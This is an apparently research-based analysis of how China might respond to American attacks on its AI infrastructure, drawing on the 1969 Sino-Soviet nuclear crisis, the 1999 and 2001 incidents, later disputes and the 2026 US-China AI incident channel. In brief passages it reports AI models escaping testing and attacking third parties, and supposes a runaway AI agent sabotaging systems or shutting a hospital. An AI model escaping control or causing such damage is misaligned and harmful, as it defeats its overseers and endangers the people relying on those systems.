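The closest precedent for a deliberate strike on a Chinese AI site is an attack that the Soviet Union hinted at in 1969 but never carried out. The targets would have been the installations behind China's nuclear weapons, which were then its most prized technology. Moscow had once supported the program, agreeing in 1957 to give China a prototype bomb, but it went back on the agreement in 1959. China tested its own device in 1964. In the early 1960s, American officials had raised the idea of a strike on the program with Moscow, without success.

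The crisis began on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops opened fire on Soviet border guards there and killed 31 people. The Soviet military build-up along the border and the invasion of Czechoslovakia the previous summer had alarmed Mao. Gerson thinks he wanted a single limited blow to discourage Moscow from attacking China. Zhou Enlai told a regional commander that China had justification but "must also have restraint", describing the aim in terms close to Mao's old maxim about just grounds and restraint.

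Moscow took the ambush as a sign of growing aggression. The two sides fought on the island again on 15 March, this time for nine hours. Soviet forces, which probably started the second battle, used at least 50 tanks and armored vehicles and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting. He also told colleagues that day that China's nuclear bases should prepare to be bombed from the air.

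The Soviet government then combined offers of talks with threats. On 21 March Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio boasted in Mandarin of nuclear rockets that China could not match. Zhou Enlai dismissed the threats as "an empty show of strength". Moscow proposed border talks in March and again in April. Beijing did not answer fully until 24 May, when it agreed on the condition that the Soviet side first admit that the existing border treaties were unequal, which Moscow was bound to reject.

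Chinese leaders became much more worried in August. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, a region with important nuclear sites. Five days later a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials had asked foreign communist parties similar questions. On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told the press about the questions to the parties but not about the one in Washington. The same day, Beijing created a group to plan evacuations and the dispersal of industry, and the next day it ordered a mobilization in the border provinces.

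Kosygin and Zhou Enlai met at Beijing airport on 11 September. Some Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet plane would be full of commandos, so they moved troops to the airport. Zhou told Kosygin that China's nuclear forces were small and that it did not want a war. But he warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end".

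The meeting calmed Chinese leaders only briefly. When they studied the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had met him when he flew home, and concluded that he might not have been speaking for his government. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of an attack on Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, only afterwards.

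On 7 October the Chinese government publicly warned that if "war maniacs" raided China's strategic sites, "that will be war, that will be aggression", and 700 million people would resist.

The two governments had meanwhile agreed to open talks in Beijing on 20 October. Mao and Lin Biao, the defense minister, suspected a trick and feared that the Soviet delegation's plane might carry nuclear weapons. On 14 October the Party leadership advised senior officials to leave the capital. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while others moved into bunkers west of Beijing. On 18 October, without Mao's prior approval, Lin ordered the nuclear missile force to prepare for launch, though he insisted that only Mao could authorize firing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on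 full alert.

Lin stayed awake until the Soviet plane had landed safely. The talks opened on schedule and dragged on for decades, but the nuclear crisis was over.

### What the threats achieved

Gerson treats the crisis as a rare case in which nuclear threats successfully coerced a country, because they brought China to the negotiating table. The CIA concluded the same at the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could take some encouragement from this, because a threat to a prized technology changed Beijing's behavior without being carried out.

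But China did not give up its nuclear program. It tested two nuclear devices on 23 and 29 September, while it was preparing for war, although it announced them late and with little publicity. Moscow had asked only for border talks, not for an end to the program, so the case is not evidence of how China would have answered that demand. Agreeing to discuss a river border was also a much smaller concession than abandoning a bid for AI dominance would be.

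Gerson also offers an explanation for why Beijing changed its mind. Chinese leaders ignored threats on the radio in March but took them seriously once they knew that Moscow was asking foreign governments how they would react. He suggests that a state is unlikely to ask this unless it is prepared to act. If the same reasoning applied to AI, Chinese leaders might dismiss an American think-tank report about strikes on data centers but be alarmed by news that Washington was asking its allies how they would react to such strikes.

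Once China's leaders believed the Soviet threat, their judgment suffered. Three times in September and October they convinced themselves that an attack was imminent. When nothing happened on 1 October, China's National Day, they took this as proof that the attack was still to come. Lin proposed draining a reservoir near Beijing in case Soviet forces blew up the dam, and Zhou Enlai objected that the water would flood dozens of communities. Lin's alert order included a type of missile not yet in service. Gerson points out that Moscow might have detected the alert, mistaken it for preparations to fire, and struck first.

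American officials saw the danger of an accident too. The State Department's John Holdridge told a Soviet diplomat that he worried about escalation if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision, according to a declassified document from the National Security Archive (2001).

China threatened to respond mainly with a "people's war", a long conventional conflict in which its huge army and population would wear down the invader, rather than with its few nuclear weapons. This frightened Moscow. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official who later defected, said the Soviet leadership had a nightmare vision of millions of Chinese crossing the border. If China lost computing sites to an attack, it might likewise respond wherever it was strongest, and not necessarily by attacking American data centers.

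Moscow probably never intended to attack. Gerson finds no available evidence that it seriously considered a nuclear strike, though it may have given more thought to a conventional one. State Department analysts at the time doubted that the Soviet Union would attack, because it could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and China might rebuild. An attacker considering AI sites would face the same two problems.

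### Why China's weakness limits the lesson

In 1969 the CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. Mao had said a few months earlier that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power". China was also in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society. Leaders in that position had good reason both to accept talks and to panic. Leaders who were confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike would feel less pressure to do either and have more ways to hit back.

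China could threaten the Soviet Union with a mass army because the two countries shared a long land border, but that army could not reach the United States. Chinese leaders also feared a nuclear attack on Beijing, so their evacuation and alert do not show how much they would have risked to protect the nuclear installations alone. A conventional American missile strike on a data center might alarm China's leaders today less, if they could tell that the missiles were conventional and that no others were coming.

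The evidence about Lin Biao needs particular care because much of it comes from his secretary's memoir and other later Chinese accounts. Lin died in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao, so later writers had reasons to make him look reckless or to defend him. The central Chinese and Russian archives remain difficult to use.

### How the argument could be settled

The 1999 and 2001 cases may still be useful, because Beijing behaved in several of the same ways in 1969. It refused a leader's telephone call, left messages unanswered for weeks and sounded defiant in public. Yet Mao had told Zhou Enlai to prepare for talks as early as 22 March. American officials who read silence as hostility in 1999 or 2001 would probably have made the same mistake in 1969. If these habits appeared in both mild disputes and a nuclear scare, it is reasonable to expect at least some of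 them after an attack on AI infrastructure.

The evidence about intent can also be used against the skeptic's view. Chinese leaders probably thought the embassy bombing was deliberate, yet they made demands and suspended talks instead of using force. No other case shows how they respond to what they see as a deliberate American attack that kills Chinese citizens in peacetime. The wars in Korea and Vietnam are not obviously better comparisons, since they began with armies moving near China's borders.

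This reply is convincing about how Beijing communicates, but much less convincing about whether it would fight. In 1999 China's leaders could avoid escalating because Clinton denied that the bombing was deliberate, and they expected no second attack on China. Their restraint then cannot show what they would do if there were no such denial and they expected another attack.

Chinese records of the leadership meetings in May 1999 would be the most useful evidence, especially if they showed whether anyone proposed a military response and why the others rejected it. If the leaders ruled out force because they accepted that Clinton had not ordered the bombing, the skeptic would be largely right. If they held back because a war would have ruined the economy, the case would apply more widely, since that reason does not depend on who gave the order. If they lacked the means to strike back, their restraint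 would be weak evidence of how a stronger China would respond.

Those records are closed, but Beijing could provide other evidence. In October 1969 it declared that a raid on its strategic sites would mean war. A similar official statement naming data centers would show that its leaders wanted Washington to believe that striking them would also mean war. Washington would still have to judge whether they meant it, and it misjudged China's warnings in 1950.

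## Whether China today would act as it did in 1999 and 2001

Jiang Zemin had few ways to hurt the United States in May 1999 and strong economic reasons not to try. Xi Jinping, who has led China since November 2012, has far more ways to do it and depends less on American buyers. He also shares power with fewer people than Jiang did, and he has removed many of his own senior generals. Three later disputes with Washington, in 2009, 2022 and 2023, help show which habits of the Jiang years have survived.

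### Power and dependence, then and now

| | At the time of the two incidents | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Size of China's economy | $1.1 trillion in 1999, about 11 percent of the American economy | $18.7 trillion in 2024, a little under two-thirds of the American economy |
| Share of Chinese exports going to the United States | About 21 percent in 1999 | About 15 percent in 2024 and 11 percent in 2025 |
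| Nuclear warheads | About 230 | A little over 600 in 2024 |
| Intercontinental missiles | About 20 able to reach the continental United States | About 400 |
| Conventional missiles able to reach American bases in Asia | Almost none, since most of the force could reach only Taiwan | Most of about 1,300 medium-range missiles, which can reach Japan, and 500 intermediate-range ones, which can reach Guam; some can carry nuclear warheads instead |
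| Cyber access to American infrastructure | Hackers defaced government websites | Long-term access to some communications, energy, transport and water networks |

The economic figures come from the World Bank and Chinese customs. The recent missile and warhead counts are US Defense Department estimates, and the 1999 warhead count is a later estimate by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists.

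Sales to the United States were worth about 4 percent of China's output in 1999 and about 2 percent in 2025. Losing them would still hurt, but it would not threaten China's whole plan for development, which is what Godwin thinks Jiang wanted to protect. Beijing has also learned to use trade to pressure other governments. When President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs in April 2025, China responded within two days with its own tariffs and with export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The two governments agreed that October to a truce that is due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia.

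Even the loss of American AI chips would deter China less than it once might have. Washington already limits what Chinese companies can buy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they order few of the chips they are still allowed to buy. If Beijing expects to lose access to the chips anyway, it has less reason to hold back to keep that access.

The missiles give Xi choices that Jiang did not have. In 1999 China could hit American territory only with nuclear weapons, which its leaders would not have used over an embassy. Today it could use conventional missiles to destroy hangars at Kadena, the base on Okinawa from which the EP-3 took off. Such an attack would bring Japan into the conflict, which makes the option less attractive.

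A cyberattack would be quicker and easier to deny. In February 2024 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of critical infrastructure companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much of this access still works. Using it would reveal it, so China's leaders might prefer to save it for a war over Taiwan.

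China also has more to lose, because its economy now depends on networks and satellites that American forces could attack in return, which was hardly true in 1999. The figures show that Beijing could respond sooner and in more ways, but whether it would do so depends partly on who makes the decision.

### Xi's control over decisions

The Politburo Standing Committee has seven members, as it did under Jiang, but Xi dominates it. He ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and began a third term as Party leader in 2022. His control of the armed forces is even tighter. According to Kamphausen (2023), in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*, Xi reorganized the PLA in 2015–16 and revived a rule that gives the final word on military affairs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post he holds. Kamphausen judges that no recent Chinese leader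 has had as much influence over the army.

Xi also leads the Central National Security Commission, which the Party announced in November 2013 to coordinate the police, spy agencies, army and diplomats. Jiang had nothing like it in May 1999, and the embassy bombing was reportedly one reason the Party set up a smaller coordinating group the following year. In principle, the commission could prevent a repeat of 2001, when ministries sometimes refused to share intelligence with each other. But most of its known work concerns threats inside China, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would manage a crisis with the United States.

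The Central Military Commission had seven members in late 2022, including Xi. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had expelled or begun to investigate five of the other six, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general and one of the few with combat experience. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversaw military discipline, remained.

A decision to retaliate might come faster today, because Xi does not have to win over colleagues as Jiang apparently did on 8 May 1999. The time saved could be small, though, since the Politburo met and made its decisions within hours of the bombing.

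Decisions might also take longer, because ministries and commanders have to wait when one man must approve everything. Jiang could leave awkward tasks to Hu Jintao in both crises, but Xi has not promoted an obvious successor who could do the same. Generals new to their posts may ask for instructions on matters their predecessors would have settled themselves.

The more worrying possibility is that Xi would make decisions based on bad information. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, which draws on years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, warns that frightened subordinates can keep bad news from leaders during a crisis. An air-defense commander who had failed to stop a missile would have a reason to play down his mistakes. The army probably played down its own mistakes in its account of the 2001 collision, and officers today have more to fear from Xi than their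 predecessors did from Jiang.

The removals could instead make Xi more careful, since a leader who has just dismissed his top commanders may doubt that their replacements could win a fight. They also make it less plausible that the army could push him into a fight. A general today seems very unlikely to shape the leader's opinion as Xiong Guangkai reportedly did in 1999, although an adviser who told Xi only what he already believed could do as much harm.

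### Nationalism online

China had about four million internet users in mid-1999. The day after the bombing, *People's Daily* opened an online forum for denouncing NATO. But most of the public depended on television and newspapers, so the government could keep American apologies from them for three days. By 2025 more than 1.1 billion people were online. If a missile hit a data center near a Chinese city, residents would probably post videos of the fire before the Standing Committee met.

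The state's means of control have grown too. Social media companies must verify who their users are, employ large numbers of censors and remove whatever the authorities tell them to. Xi has never allowed street protests against a foreign country on the scale of the anti-Japanese marches of September 2012, which took place two months before he took over.

Nationalism can still hurt China's leaders despite their control over it, because their own media encourage it. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan in August 2022, Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that Chinese forces could shoot down her plane if warning shots failed. She landed safely, and many users of the social network Weibo complained that their government had embarrassed itself. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that Chinese people were rational in their patriotism.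 Censors could delete the complaints, but officials had helped raise expectations of a stronger response.

Weiss's argument about protest as a signal may therefore apply less well today. In 2001 a ban on demonstrations signaled to Washington that Beijing wanted to settle, because Beijing had allowed them two years earlier. Under Xi everyone expects a ban, so American officials could learn little from one. Large permitted marches outside the US embassy would be a stronger signal than they were in 1999, because Xi would be breaking with his own practice.

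### Three later incidents

On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US Navy surveillance ship, about 120 kilometers south of Hainan. Two of them, both trawlers, stopped in its path, and men on board tried to snag its towed sonar equipment with poles. Nobody died, and the *Impeccable* left, then returned with a destroyer as escort. Beijing argued, as it had after the EP-3 collision, that the United States had no right to spy in China's exclusive economic zone. Three days later Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi, who had been ambassador in Washington during the EP-3 crisis, met Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, and they agreed that both sides should avoid such incidents.

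Beijing reacted much more strongly to Pelosi's visit. The PLA waited until she had left Taiwan, then held live-fire exercises around the island and launched ballistic missiles. Japan said five of them landed in its exclusive economic zone. On 5 August Beijing canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and illegal drugs.

Beijing's choice of which talks to stop resembles its list of 10 May 1999. Both times, it stopped talks that Washington wanted more than Beijing did and left trade with the United States alone. But the exercises had no counterpart in 1999 or 2001. They look more like the missile tests of 1995–96. This suggests that the subject of a dispute matters at least as much as China's strength, since Beijing fired missiles in a dispute about Taiwan even when it was weak.

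The break also lasted longer. Military contacts resumed about eight months after the embassy bombing, but after Pelosi's visit the two presidents did not agree to restore them until November 2023, fifteen months later.

The roles were reversed in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon entered American airspace. On 3 February China expressed regret for the intrusion and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon. Much like the American statement of April 2001, China's expressed regret for an intrusion, gave an innocent explanation and admitted no guilt.

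An American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. The Chinese defense ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That June, President Joe Biden said he thought Xi had not known where the balloon was. Biden had no obvious way of knowing this, but if he was right, Xi first had to find out what his own side had done, as Jiang had in 2001.

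| Part of the 1999–2001 pattern | *Impeccable*, 2009 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blame for Washington | Yes | Yes | Yes, after an expression of regret |
| Demand for an apology | Not prominent; Beijing wanted the surveillance to stop | Not prominent; Beijing wanted less American support for Taiwan | Not prominent; Beijing wanted Washington to repair the damage |
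| Canceled or suspended contacts | No | Yes, on a larger scale | No new list |
| Refusal to take a senior American's call | No known case | Military talks cut off | Yes |
| Large protests at American missions | No | No | No |
| No use of the armed forces to apply pressure | Mostly; civilian vessels did the blocking | No; large exercises and missile launches | Yes |
| Next meeting of foreign-policy chiefs | After three days | After about seven weeks | After two weeks |

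In all three incidents, Beijing used angry language and returned to diplomacy early, but crowds of protesters did not reappear. Whether it was ready to cut off contacts depended on the dispute. It did so only in 2022, when military talks were again among those it stopped. None of the three incidents killed a Chinese citizen or damaged property inside China, so they are better evidence of Beijing's diplomatic habits than of how it would respond to a deadly attack.

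### The military channels and how they have worked

The Quincy Institute lists six arrangements between China and the United States for communicating and avoiding incidents: a 1998 maritime consultation agreement, a 2008 telephone link between the defense ministries, two 2014 agreements on announcing exercises and behaving safely at sea and in the air, a 2016 cybercrime hotline, and a 2019 working group on crisis communication. It considers them inadequate because they set rules for pilots and captains but do little to help the leaders who would decide whether to escalate.

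These channels also tend to fail when they are most needed. Beijing would not use the 1998 agreement after the EP-3 collision, canceled meetings under it in 2022 and refused Austin's call in 2023. In June 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed a direct military line during a visit to Beijing, and China refused.

Kamphausen's explanation is that Beijing distrusts such "guardrails" because they seem to legitimize American patrols near China, which it wants to end. A captain who can telephone when he gets too close has less reason to stay away. This motive would not apply in the same way after a strike on a data center, when China would not be trying to discourage routine patrols. But Chinese leaders might still refuse a call because they had not agreed on what to say, or because answering would look weak.

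One call did get through in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that no attack was coming, and the scare passed. Milley's news was good and true, but an American general calling after a strike would have to explain an attack that had already happened and promise that no more would follow.

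Contacts improved in 2026. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing a *South China Morning Post* report, says the restored line had seen little use since 2023. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command faces Taiwan, in the first meeting at that level in two years. The Taiwanese-owned newspaper *World Journal*, citing another *Post* report, says the two sides want channels for presidents, defense ministers and front-line commanders.

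On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Taiwan's *United Daily News*, the White House left the memorandum off its own list of results, and the Pentagon had not confirmed it a day later. In its announcement, the ministry did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline or what kind of incident would require a call.

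Officials from the Chinese and American militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for what China's defense ministry counts as the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group. UA.News calls it the first, but the ministry is probably right, since the group has existed since 2019. China sent a senior colonel, the deputy head of a regional bureau, who could discuss procedures but had no more power to settle a crisis than the diplomats of 1999.

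On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, again citing the *Post*, reported that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing work on the memorandum. This time the delay came from Washington, which fits poorly with Kamphausen's 2023 judgment that Beijing was fundamentally uninterested in such arrangements. However, China gives up little by agreeing to a channel in calm times. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, expects communication between commanders to prevent some misunderstandings without ending the rivalry behind them.

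### The AI dialogue and incident channel

American officials first raised the dangers of AI with China at a high level in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials treated the American worry about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

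The Trump administration showed little interest at first. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments.

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first dialogue under Trump in September, at a round of trade talks in the United States. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump then agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. According to Bessent, when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence",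 or SI.) The Chinese version is vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, with no mention of military operations.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, *United Daily News* reported, and the presidents were to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

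The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the text will define an incident and who will answer at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example.

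These are cases in which an AI system does the damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds deliberate attacks that use AI, but nobody quoted in the coverage mentions an attack on an AI system or the building that houses it. Either government could still use the channel after such an attack, if the officials at the other end answered. Its most likely use would be to rule out an accident. If Chinese engineers found their training systems failing, they might ask whether an American AI agent had escaped control. An honest "yes" could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but a false one would ruin the channel for the next emergency.

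The AI dialogue might survive a crisis better than the military lines have, because it operates within the mechanism for trade consultations, as the commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In both 1999 and 2022, Beijing formally suspended military contacts but left trade off its list of suspensions. Vice Premier He is also a Politburo member, which puts him closer to the center of power than Tang Jiaxuan was. However, Beijing stalled the WTO talks in 1999 without announcing it, and it could do the same to the AI dialogue.

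Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods if both sides can protect sensitive information. That would be very difficult after an attack on a data center, because China would not want to tell the attacker how much had been destroyed.

### The case for faster retaliation and the case for caution

Those who expect a stronger China to retaliate sooner can cite its military power and its behavior. Karl Eikenberry, a retired American general and diplomat, writes in the foreword to Kamphausen's volume that China's leaders are increasingly inclined to use their military power to coerce the United States and China's neighbors. Kamphausen writes that Beijing often sees a crisis as a chance to change the status quo in its favor, whereas Washington wants to restore the status quo. He quotes Chen Xiancai, a Chinese scholar of the Taiwan dispute, who wrote that "crisis escalation is often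 the only way to resolve a crisis".

The 2025 trade war supports this view better than most military incidents do. Washington acted deliberately and openly, and China retaliated within days and kept up the pressure until it got a truce. Xi may have concluded that prompt retaliation works. He would have good reason to try it again after an attack on a data center, perhaps by cutting off rare earths on the first day. But an export ban doesn't kill anyone, and Beijing can lift it when it wants to settle.

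The case that China would still be cautious rests on a long record. The Quincy Institute counts nine major crises between China and the United States since 1949. In most of them, it finds, leaders on both sides tried to avoid combat, and neither issued an extreme ultimatum tied to a clear threat of major escalation. During the Vietnam War, Beijing let Washington know that it wanted to avoid a direct clash and would match American escalation without going beyond it. In 2022, the PLA held its fire until Nancy Pelosi had left Taiwan. In October 2025, Beijing publicly accused the National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's standard time but announced no reprisal.

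Despite this record, the Quincy Institute thinks a severe crisis has become more likely, because the two countries distrust each other more and their forces operate closer together. Kamphausen's findings are less one-sided than they first appear. He suggests that China may accept a sharper escalation when the United States is not directly involved, which implies that American involvement still makes it more careful. His conference met in July 2022 and the volume appeared in September 2023, when relations were close to their worst, whereas in 2026 Xi and Trump planned to meet four times.

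The two sides are partly talking about different things. Those who expect faster retaliation point mainly to exercises, dangerous interceptions and trade measures, while those who expect caution point out that none of these led to fighting between Chinese and American forces. Xi could easily combine the two by retaliating quickly and visibly without killing Americans. If an attack killed no one in China, this seems more likely than a repeat of 1999, when Beijing canceled meetings and waited for an apology.

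If an attack on China's AI infrastructure killed Chinese engineers or guards, the later incidents would offer little guidance on how China would respond, because American weapons last killed Chinese citizens in Belgrade. Jiang Zemin, who led China then, did not have the missiles that Xi Jinping has now.

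## What the record implies for different kinds of attack on AI infrastructure

How Xi Jinping would use the options that Jiang lacked depends partly on the kind of attack he faced. Four cases cover most of the range:

- covert cyber sabotage of a training cluster, the linked chips on which a company trains a large AI model
- a cyberattack that becomes public
- a strike on computing that a Chinese company owns abroad
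- a missile strike on a data center in China that kills people

In each case below, the United States is the attacker and the two countries are otherwise at peace. The forecasts extrapolate from the four views of 1999 and 2001 and from two recent events: alleged American hacking of China's time service and Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf.

### The hacking of the National Time Service Center

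In a post on 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time and supplies it to the communications, finance, power, transport and defense sectors. The ministry said the agency had stolen information from staff members' devices in 2022 through a foreign phone brand's messaging service, according to *China says the U.S. used dozens of 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune. It said that in 2023 and 2024 the agency used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's networks and tried to enter a key timing system. The ministry claimed to have evidence but included none in the post.

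It also said it had advised the center on how to remove the risks. The report mentions no demand for an apology, compensation or punishment, and Beijing announced no reprisal. The US embassy did not address the accusation and instead called Chinese cyberattacks the most active and persistent threat to the American government and companies. The two governments agreed to their trade truce before the end of the month.

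The subject came up again in early March 2026, when a reporter asked about American plans to use AI to look for weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had hacked China's critical infrastructure, and prepared for later attacks on it, even before the development of AI. She said China had expressed its concern "through multiple channels" and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

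Beijing can evidently tolerate a serious intrusion and choose when to publicize it. At least nine months passed between the last alleged attack and the accusation, although Chinese investigators may not have discovered the attack immediately, and Chinese hackers may have retaliated in secret. The ministry described damage that the intruders could have caused but did not claim that any clocks had stopped, so the case is better evidence about espionage than about sabotage that destroys months of work.

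### Covert sabotage of a training cluster

China's leaders might not know for weeks that anyone had attacked them. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so engineers would first have to rule out bad chips and faulty code. The leaders would probably make no statement, demand or protest in the first days.

Secrecy would give the leaders more freedom than Jiang had in 1999. With no crowds to satisfy, they could decide whether and when to respond. This fits the view that China's top leaders contain such disputes. But they would still depend on what others told them, this time mainly the company and the Ministry of State Security. Officials who had failed to keep intruders out would have reason to exaggerate the attacker's skill, much as the army probably made its account of the 2001 collision more favorable to itself.

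Chinese leaders could also blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. A third country with the same motive could attack a Chinese cluster, and Beijing would probably suspect Washington first.

If Chinese leaders were sure the United States was responsible, they would probably complain in private, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents, and demand that the attacks stop. They would be less likely to seek an apology, because apologizing would require Washington to admit to the operation. Any settlement would be tacit. The intrusions would stop or become rarer, and neither government would mention them.

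The delayed response could be much larger. According to Cunningham, the embassy bombing led China to build cyber forces. After successful sabotage, its leaders would want better defenses and the ability to sabotage American clusters. Chinese hackers already have access to some American networks, so a covert reprisal might come within weeks. American officials might not connect it with their own operation, particularly if few of them knew about that operation.

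Beijing would probably also hide more of its AI work. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, already predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI. Sabotage would give it more reason to do so, and the next American estimate of China's progress would be less reliable.

A skeptic might accept most of this forecast, because the attack kills nobody and Washington can deny involvement. We have moderate confidence that a single covert attack would cause no public crisis in the first weeks. We have low confidence about what would happen later, because outsiders would not have seen any covert reprisals for earlier intrusions.

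### A cyberattack made public

In 2025 the Chinese government chose to disclose the hacking, so it could decide what to ask for. It would have less control if an American newspaper or a visible failure revealed an attack. Nationalists might then ask why their government had said nothing, which is the kind of pressure Gries describes.

In the first days, the Foreign Ministry would probably condemn Washington while security officials published selected evidence. Beijing might demand an explanation, an end to the operations and punishment of those responsible. Censors would probably tolerate angry posts, and police would keep people away from American embassies and consulates. If the attack had only delayed work and destroyed data, the leaders might add a reversible penalty, such as limits on rare earth exports.

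Washington could plausibly blame an accident, since American companies' AI models have escaped from testing and attacked third parties, as TechRadar notes. American officials could say that a runaway AI agent had caused the damage and apologize without admitting to a hostile decision, as Clinton did after the embassy bombing. Jiang settled in 1999 although he probably doubted the American explanation. Xi would have more to fear from a false explanation, because he would expect further attacks. Chinese officials might not believe even a true explanation, since in 1999 they found it inconceivable that every American check had broken down.

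Beijing's longer-term response would resemble its response to covert sabotage, but publicity would make it easier to justify replacing foreign software and equipment. Confidence in this forecast is moderate if the attack only causes delay, but low if it also shuts down a hospital or a power supply and people die.

### Whether cyber sabotage would avoid large-scale retaliation

Wilkins quotes Stokes's claim that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes bases this on states' partial acceptance of cyberattacks, and the time service case gives the claim limited support. Delaney also considers cyberattacks normal, but sees missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside accepted conduct.

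The attacker also benefits because responsibility is hard to prove. Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state's threat to punish attacks is a weak deterrent against an attacker who can stay hidden.

However, most of the cyberattacks that states have tolerated achieved little. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have almost always been tactical, partly because attackers could not predict the effects and had too few experts. He expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts and allow operations with much wider effects. If he is right, past tolerance is weak evidence of how a government would react to a cyberattack that crippled its national AI program.

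The reason for the sabotage also counts against Stokes's claim, because Washington would hardly take the risk for an unimportant system. If Chinese leaders also thought the system would decide the balance of power, losing it to hackers could seem as serious as losing it to bombs. The claim is most likely to hold if Americans value the target more than the Chinese do, which is possible. Stokes finds in his CNAS report that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet, and might never be, the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

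An attack may also look more threatening than the attacker intended because, as Delaney points out, AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. A cluster that trains commercial models might also analyze satellite images for the PLA. Chinese leaders who found intruders there could mistake sabotage of an AI project for preparation for war.

Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Delaney suggests a state could begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage to show a rival what it will not accept, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happens. But Beijing could heed the warning only if it knew who had sent it, and Washington would then lose deniability.

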